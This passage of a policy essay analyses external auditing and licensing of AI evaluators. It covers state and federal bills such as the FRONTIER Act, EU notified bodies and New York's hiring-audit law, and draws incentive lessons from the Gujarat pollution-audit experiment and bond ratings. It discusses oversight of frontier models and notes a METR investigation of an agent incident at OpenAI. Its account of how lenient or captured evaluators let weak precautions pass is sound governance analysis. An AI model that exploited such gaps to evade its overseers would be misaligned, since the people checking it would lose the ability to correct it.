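The second law is closer to licensing. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI rules must first join a public register. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

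The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813. It objected that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods, even though a state designation would carry weight with customers and courts. It also considered the bill premature, because California had not yet decided which uses of AI need outside verification. The first objection is more serious, although the agency could meet it by writing demanding criteria.

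### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which European product safety law has used for decades. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has assessed and reported to the European Commission as fit to examine products before they go on sale. It must be competent, insured and independent of the companies it assesses. For an AI system, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can examine the training data. Its certificates last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The member state can suspend or withdraw the body's status.

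Among the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric systems may need a notified body, mainly when the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. A lender that builds its own credit model, for example, does its own assessment and declares that the model complies.

Notified bodies have also missed serious fraud. The French company PIP made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that assessed PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the switch. The EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect business records or make surprise visits, though they had to act if they saw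 evidence of a problem. EU rules on medical devices now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

TÜV Rheinland had official approval and repeated access to the site, but it did not compare PIP's account with the records of PIP's suppliers. The same kind of comparison would expose decisions missing from the lender's log.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US plan for licensing evaluators is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. In June they had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which already called for audits by IVOs, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress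 begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two examinations. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
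| Question | Has the company followed its published safety framework? | Do the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Evaluator | A competent third party, without a licence | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Restrictions the company may impose | Bans on notes and copies, on-premises review, confidentiality | Reasonable security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
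| Who receives the report first | The company | The company and the government, simultaneously |

The largest companies would need both a compliance audit and an assessment. The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois Act. The assessment is new and requires much more judgement. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. An IVO would therefore have to weigh, for instance, faster drug research against the chance of a devastating cyberattack. It could use records and test results, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each side.

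An IVO could demand unredacted materials and access to staff and systems. The report would have to describe any material limits the company placed on that access. METR had to negotiate for a similar right at OpenAI. Delivering the report to the company and officials at the same time would also stop the company from withholding a critical report or asking for changes before officials see it. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the company a draft, so the two could still negotiate the wording before delivery.

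After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The company would have to send that opinion, along with a summary of the findings, to the government within 30 days of the original report. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the company and the government. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings.

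The public would get a redacted version, but officials could see the full assessment and the evidence behind it on request. They could also have a redaction reviewed if they thought it too broad. The bill is less consistent about the compliance audit. One clause gives officials only a redacted report, while another requires a company that redacts a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

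An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible after a new finding. It also says that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risks, and names the Illinois Act among the laws this clause targets.

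An applicant for a licence would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on problems, and who will do the work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence for misleading the government about its plan, departing from the plan, losing its independence, using obsolete methods or neglecting its duties.

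An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out.

The threat of losing its licence would be an important deterrent, because an IVO would face few others. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the assessment rules, but none for an IVO, even one that knowingly misrepresents its findings. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

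Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection for auditors, since those who earn modest fees might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they reject blanket immunity and would protect only auditors who followed established good practice, whereas the bill makes protection depend mainly on having a licence.

### An auditor of auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a government department would supervise evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit would write standards for AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. The government would have final approval of the standards, but the nonprofit could pay staff more than the civil service does and revise its methods faster.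 To make capture less likely, its board would include many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

They also propose an accreditation programme to increase the number of auditors. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers extra training, since they already have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

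| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Whether anyone has to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body | A company's system for managing AI | No |
| EU notified bodies | A member state | A system's documentation and the provider's quality management | Providers of some high-risk systems |
| FRONTIER Act | The US Commerce Department | Whether a developer's precautions are good enough | The largest developers, if the bill passes |
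| Brundage and colleagues | An accreditation programme, later under an oversight body | A developer's safety and security claims and practices | Not until governments require it |

Brundage and colleagues identify a tension that affects all four schemes. Rigid standards lead auditors to tick boxes and miss the real risks, while loose ones let companies shop around for a favorable opinion. They suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. They would also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and would measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion, which nobody yet knows for AI audits.

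### Where things stand in December 2026

Six companies have promised to hire auditors before any of the new US systems is running. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and agreed on its deadlines in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each has committed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

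The commitment on auditors, as Stan lists it, does not specify what qualifications they need, what they will examine, what access they will get or when they must finish. The companies are also due to hire them a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors might check. The pledge may still create early demand for auditors, and if the companies publish the contracts, these will show what access each company is willing to grant.

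California may go further with the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026), evaluators assigned by the state would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

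Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that the state could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, and that California's attorney general supports the bill. A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly on how they divide their computing power, and outsiders would verify the reports. Neither bill has passed, and a federal law could override them. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of whether an IVO system would be feasible.

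### What existing audit mandates have produced

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor does not need a licence or accreditation. The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

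*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or override human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, and readers cannot tell from the published audits alone which explanation is right.

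*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners about the same law. It reports that auditors had trouble getting data and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. An accreditation scheme could have helped with the disagreement over legitimacy, but it would not have brought in employers that had excluded themselves.

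Enforcement did little to correct this. The city department responsible checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) attributes the law's apparent failure to change what employers do to its narrow scope. The comptroller's figures suggest that weak checking was also a cause, since the department missed most of the potential violations at the companies it examined.

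The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies much less room to exclude themselves from audits. The European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that need a yearly audit, starting with 19 in April 2023. The first audit reports appeared in late November 2024, mostly from the four largest accounting firms. For each legal duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the audit is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The company may redact the published report, but the Commission receives the complete version.

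The overall grade is not very informative, because one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a minor gap in its paperwork can get the same grade as one that ignores serious risks, and readers have to read the individual conclusions to tell them apart. An auditor may also decline to give an opinion on some point if the report explains why. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. Still, the audits produced a report for every service the Act covered, which did not happen under New York's law.

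### A market, an inspectorate, or neither yet

Supporters of a competitive market think private evaluators can recruit specialists and change their methods faster than a government can. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, the group that developed the idea of IVOs, compares the work of IVOs to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises. OpenAI also supports independent audits. In September it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

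The comparison with crash tests is only partly apt. Crash laboratories put every car through the same test, so buyers can compare the scores. Each IVO would propose its own methods, and two developers could pass quite different examinations. Competition among IVOs would improve quality only if someone could tell rigorous examinations from lenient ones and reward the rigorous ones. A developer choosing an IVO may prefer a lenient one.

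A public inspectorate stops developers from choosing their own evaluators, as the ASSURE Act would. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports on a related proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office and a social life with staff find it hard to criticise them. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits this risk by generally moving them to another site within seven years. State-assigned AI evaluators could rotate more often.

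Public inspectors also face political pressure. The federal government's AI evaluators work in a Commerce Department division that is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Inspectors whose superiors want a model released or its developer punished have a conflict of interest too. Giving several governments a say over the board, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would weaken that pressure.

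Critics of mandatory audits doubt that anyone is ready to do them. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told Illinois legislators that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks that even a million documents are useless to auditors who can't talk to the staff.

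There is a shortage of evaluators, but that is a better reason to phase audits in than to abandon them, since few people will train for a job that nobody has to pay for. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for the shortage, as the first assessments would be due a year after the government licenses an IVO with room for clients. Box-ticking is harder to prevent. New York's law required a simple ratio, and most of the ratios reported were acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to answer a far broader question, which is harder to do with a checklist, but it would also be harder to show that an evaluator had answered badly.

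### Whether the threat of losing a licence works

In principle, an IVO that could lose its licence when a verified model fails has a strong reason to be careful. Whether it does depends on how often failures come to light. Let s be what an evaluator saves each year by doing a shallow assessment, q the increase in the yearly chance of a visible failure, r the chance that the government then revokes the licence, and V what the licence is worth. The threat deters a profit-seeking evaluator only if

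q × r × V > s

Suppose a shallow assessment saves the evaluator $500,000 and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible failure. Even if the government always revokes the licence after such a failure, and the licence is worth $10 million in future profit, the expected loss is only $10,000, so the evaluator still comes out $490,000 ahead. The licence would have to be worth more than $500 million for the threat of revocation alone to deter the evaluator.

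A clean record is also weak evidence that an evaluator is careful when failures are rare. Suppose a careful evaluator's clients each have a 0.1% chance of a visible failure per year, and a careless evaluator's clients each have a 1% chance. If each evaluator has five clients for ten years, the careful one has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, but the careless one still has a 61% chance. To be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below 1%, an observer would need about 300 client-years without a failure, which would take 50 years with six developers. These figures are invented, but the result would be much the same with others as long as failures are rare and there are few developers.

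The evaluator's staff may care about more than profit, and a disaster would damage their reputations. But those motives would exist without a licence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's shallow work can be discovered before a disaster, because the test is whether a verified model had adequate precautions, and officials can order a new assessment to check the IVO's findings. Suppose they repeat one report in five, and each repeat has a 60% chance of exposing shallow work, so that each report carries a 12% risk of discovery. An IVO that files two reports a year then faces a 23% annual risk. If its licence is worth $10 million, its expected loss is $2.3 million, far more than the $500,000 it saves through shallow work, and almost all of this deterrent comes from the repeat assessments.

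Experience with financial audits suggests that inspectors would find plenty of poor work. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had failed in some respect to gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, inspections reveal far more poor work than corporate collapses do.

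Revocation is also harder to use when there are few evaluators. If two IVOs each evaluated three developers, revoking one licence would leave three developers without an evaluator, and officials might hesitate. US prosecutors faced a similar choice with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, which left four large firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, it paid $456 million and avoided a conviction. If an IVO expects the same caution, r in the formula falls and the threat of revocation deters it less. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, are easier to impose. Brundage and colleagues would give their oversight body the power to fine auditors, but the FRONTIER Act's assessment rules contain no such penalty.

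The exception for IVOs that reported a weakness could also distort their reports. An IVO worried about its licence might list every conceivable problem and attach a recommendation to each. Officials would have to find the few serious warnings among hundreds of trivial ones. They could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings, and by counting it against an IVO if it ranked the problem that mattered near the bottom.

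## When the operator pays the auditor

A government can revoke an evaluator's licence only after somebody has found poor work, but a client can drop an evaluator without giving a reason. Under the Illinois Act, each developer hires its own auditor. The largest developers would also hire their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, but Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the IVOs were of the AI industry, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Critics argue that this operator-pays model pushes auditors towards leniency even if nobody intends to cheat.

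### Four premises and their objections

The argument rests on four premises:

- The operator chooses the auditor.
- The operator prefers a favourable report.
- The operator can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.
- People who rely on the report cannot easily tell whether the audit was any good.

If all four premises hold, lenient auditors win more work than strict ones, and readers cannot correct this because they cannot tell which auditors are lenient. Each premise is open to dispute.

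An operator may know better than anyone which specialists its systems need, but it does not always choose its auditor alone. In US listed companies, a committee of independent directors appoints the financial auditor, though those directors answer to shareholders, who also gain from a clean report. A law can limit the choice to competent firms, as the Illinois Act does, but some of those firms may have a reputation for being lenient.

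Many operators also have good reasons to want the truth. A lender that learns of a software fault in April will pay far less compensation than one that learns of it in November, and business customers may pay more for a product that has passed a demanding audit. But a manager who wants to know the truth privately can still want a favourable public report. The lender could have its own staff look for faults, then hire a lenient outside auditor to write the report that regulators read.

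Replacing an auditor can look bad. US listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Where few firms are qualified, an operator may have no one else to hire. But instead of dismissing the auditor, an operator can usually let the contract run out or give the auditor a narrower job next time, and neither requires an announcement.

The objections to the fourth premise appeal to reputation, liability and professional rules. An audit firm with many clients could lose all of them if one false report were discovered, so it should be careful even when a reader can't check its work. However, clients choose their auditors, and some may prefer a firm known for leniency. People harmed by a false report may be able to sue, but they must first learn that it was false, and the FRONTIER Act would block nearly all such suits against IVOs over catastrophes.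 Professional rules can require competence and punish dishonesty, but only if somebody inspects the work. All three deterrents therefore depend on how often false reports are discovered.

### The price of candour

Suppose the lender's auditor discovers that the fault behind decision 4071 affected thousands of applicants. Her firm expects to earn $5 million from the lender over the coming years. Reporting the fault raises the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points, which costs the firm an expected $2 million (0.40 × $5 million).

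If she leaves the finding out, the firm keeps the $2 million but risks exposure. Let e be the chance that someone exposes the false report, and P everything the firm would then lose, including fines, damages and other clients. Candour pays only if

e × P > $2 million

If e is 5%, P must exceed $40 million, which is eight times what the firm expects to earn from the lender. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects this figure.

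| Change | Cost of candour | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $40 million |
| The chance of exposure rises to 25% | $2 million | $8 million |
| A rotation rule halves the future fees | $1 million | $20 million |
| Three other clients, worth $5 million each, also become 10 points more likely to leave | $3.5 million | $70 million |
| A regulator assigns auditors, so candour costs no work | Nothing | Any penalty at all |

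Raising the fine only works up to a point, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If the auditor's firm is worth $10 million and a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the expected loss is at most $500,000. That is less than the fees at stake, so no fine would make honesty more profitable. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 20%, or the fees would have to fall.

### The Gujarat experiment

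The best evidence on whether these incentives distort audits comes from factories in western India. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hired and paid. The auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

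Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
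- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

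The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid an average of 24,000 rupees, although Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In the last season, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, where auditors had not been told to expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' own. The results are clearest for particulates, the solid matter in chimney smoke. The table shows the share of readings just inside the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

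| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors seem to have reported figures that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

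The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the gap also comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

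### Which part worked

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so every plant under the new rules got all of them, and the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when the fee is fixed, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors work even when their readings are repeated. If auditors are assigned but their readings aren't repeated, plants can still bribe them, and if the fee is too low, assigned auditors can't afford to take the measurements.

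When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the first year. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so another change that January could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other such plants, so the risk of a re-check probably mattered too.

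Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The fee was 21,000 rupees above the going rate, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings would cost an auditor who had been measuring nothing another 26,000. So an audit firm that cared only about this year's profit would have kept the extra money and invented the readings.

Some psychologists explain bias differently, arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, however hard they try. If they are right, the auditor in the lender example would sincerely believe that the fault was minor, so she wouldn't be weighing $2 million against a fine. Fines do little to deter people who think they are being honest. In Gujarat, though, firms changed their reports when the incentives changed, which suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate or careless. But auditors can deceive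 themselves more easily about whether an AI developer's precautions are adequate than about a pollution reading.

Conditions in Gujarat also made the reform easier to run than it would be for frontier AI. Auditors measured standard pollutants against numerical limits, and a second team could repeat a reading cheaply. The regulator also acted on what it learned, and about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity connection at least once as a penalty in the year before the study. Dozens of audit firms shared hundreds of plants, so random assignment was practical. A country with six frontier developers and a handful of auditors could also assign auditors at random, but each developer would soon have worked with all of them. Credit models are closer to the Gujarat case, since many lenders use them and an auditor can measure approval rates.

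Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the design in 2015. According to J-PAL, its software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither side can choose the other. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. If that arrangement works, it suggests that who pays the auditor matters less than who chooses the auditor. But nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison of audit reports with actual pollution since the 2015 rules took effect.

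### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone, because one agency changed who paid about four years before its main rival did. An agency grades a company's bonds by how likely the company is to repay them. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

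Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this rise, because it was measured against Moody's ratings of the same bonds. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest a typical issuer paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

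S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The second premise predicts this, since an agency has no reason to inflate the rating of a client who would barely benefit. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

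*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers another explanation for higher ratings: they may be more accurate because issuers give confidential information to the agencies they hire. The study finds that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and that these agencies became more accurate and timely than investor-paid ones in predicting defaults. On this view, S&P's ratings were too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information.

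Both explanations could be partly right. Closer contact may have made the ratings better informed overall, and S&P may still have given its most valuable clients the benefit of the doubt. Neither study had a direct check like Gujarat's repeat readings, which measured what the auditor was supposed to report. Researchers have to infer from defaults and profits whether a rating was too generous, and those also depend on luck.

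For AI, the dispute is about access. An auditor hired by the operator may well learn more than one with no ties to it, so ending that commercial relationship could make audits more independent but less well informed. A law can avoid this trade-off by giving an assigned auditor the same right of access to documents and staff as a hired one. The rating agencies of the 1970s had no such right, so they got confidential information only when clients were willing to share it.

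### Rotation

Mandatory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years. Each auditor then has less in future fees to lose by displeasing the company, and the next auditor may find what the last one missed. In 2002, three former chairmen of the SEC recommended rotation to Congress, which did not adopt it. US law requires the partner in charge of a financial audit to step aside after five years, but the firm can stay.

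The old rules in Gujarat already included rotation. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Auditors filed false reports anyway. Rotation and the threat of losing certification were not enough while plants chose their auditors and nobody repeated the readings. A firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. Rotation may still have helped, because nobody knows how much worse the reports would have been without it.

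Evidence from financial auditing is mixed. In Italy, auditors of listed companies served three-year terms and could stay for nine years at most. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors became more conservative in the last term, when they could not be reappointed. That fits the calculation above, but it also means that they were more lenient in the first six years. New auditors need time to learn how a company works, so frequent changes can make audits more independent but lower their quality. This drawback would be serious in frontier AI, where METR's investigators needed three visits to get an adequate sample for a single incident.

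### What each remedy changes

Most proposed remedies weaken one or two of the four premises and leave the others alone.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on results-based pay | The fee for this report no longer depends on its conclusions | The operator still chooses the auditor and can decline to rehire her |
| Ban on other business | The operator can't reward the auditor with consulting work | The audit fees themselves are still at stake |
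| Rotation | An auditor has less future work to lose from one client | The operator picks the successor, and other operators are watching |
| Cooling-off period | Staff can't expect a job at the operator soon after the audit | The firm still wants to be rehired |
| Pooled levy | Money comes from a common fund | The operator may still choose who gets it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The operator can neither choose nor replace the auditor | Readers still can't see the quality of the audit |
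| Random re-checks | Someone finds out whether the report was accurate | The operator still chooses, and may drop a strict auditor |
| Payment by an insurer | The payer loses money if the report is too kind | The operator chooses the insurer, which cares only about losses it covers |
| Public payment | The payer has no commercial interest in the result | Officials may have political preferences, and quality stays hidden |

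The first remedy is the most common in law and the least effective. In the lender example, independence rules like those in the Illinois Act would not change the $2 million, because the auditor's firm could lose next year's contract, not this year's fee.

Banning an auditor from doing other business with the operator helps more when that business is large. If $3 million of the $5 million in future fees came from consulting, a ban would cut the cost of candour from $2 million to $800,000. It would also prevent an auditor from reviewing controls she helped design, which Desai (2026) gives in *Schellman CEO* as a reason to question an assessor's objectivity. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, objects that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining independence or specifying how companies should handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore hire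 a firm that had advised it on its safeguards and still comply with the accord.

Pooled funding could pay for audits with a small charge on each developer. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, for an audit with continuous access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help to start. A common fund stops any one company from punishing its auditor by withholding the fee. But if the companies run the fund together, they could still deny grants to a strict auditor, and all of them might prefer more lenient ones, so the fund needs an administrator they do not appoint.

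An insurer has a better reason than most payers to want an accurate audit, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk. But that reason applies only to losses within the policy limit. If a lender is insured for $20 million and a discrimination case might cost $25 million, the insurer will want accuracy nearly as much as the public does. A $500 million policy, however, covers only a twentieth of the harm from a $10 billion catastrophe. Operators can also choose an insurer that requires a less demanding audit, although that insurer may charge more.

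Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They compare payment by insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. That caution is reasonable for payment, but the evidence from Gujarat is strong enough to justify a trial of assigning auditors and re-checking their work, at least for audits with measurable results.

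Assignment and re-checks can also cover each other's gaps. Assignment removes the reward for leniency but gives the auditor no reason to work hard, which re-checks supply by catching shallow work. Without assignment, the operator could drop any auditor who does well on the re-checks. With both in place, the operator still prefers a favourable report, but this does little harm if it can't act on that preference.

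### Evaluators who take no fee

An evaluator who refuses payment is still not independent if the operator controls something else she needs. Few outsiders can study a frontier model's training or internal use without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on future access may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put it at risk. Future access then replaces future fees in the calculation, and it may be worth more than $5 million to a research organisation whose staff, donors and influence all depend on access to AI companies.

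METR accepted nothing from OpenAI for its investigation except free use of the company's models, but it acknowledged that the need for good relations with AI companies had influenced its drafting. OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond requests for redactions, and METR changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while OpenAI limited the public report to 30. Readers can't tell how much milder the published wording is than the first draft, though nothing suggests that METR's conclusions are wrong.

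Redactions can also remove most of the evidence a reader needs to judge a conclusion. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the extent of these redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

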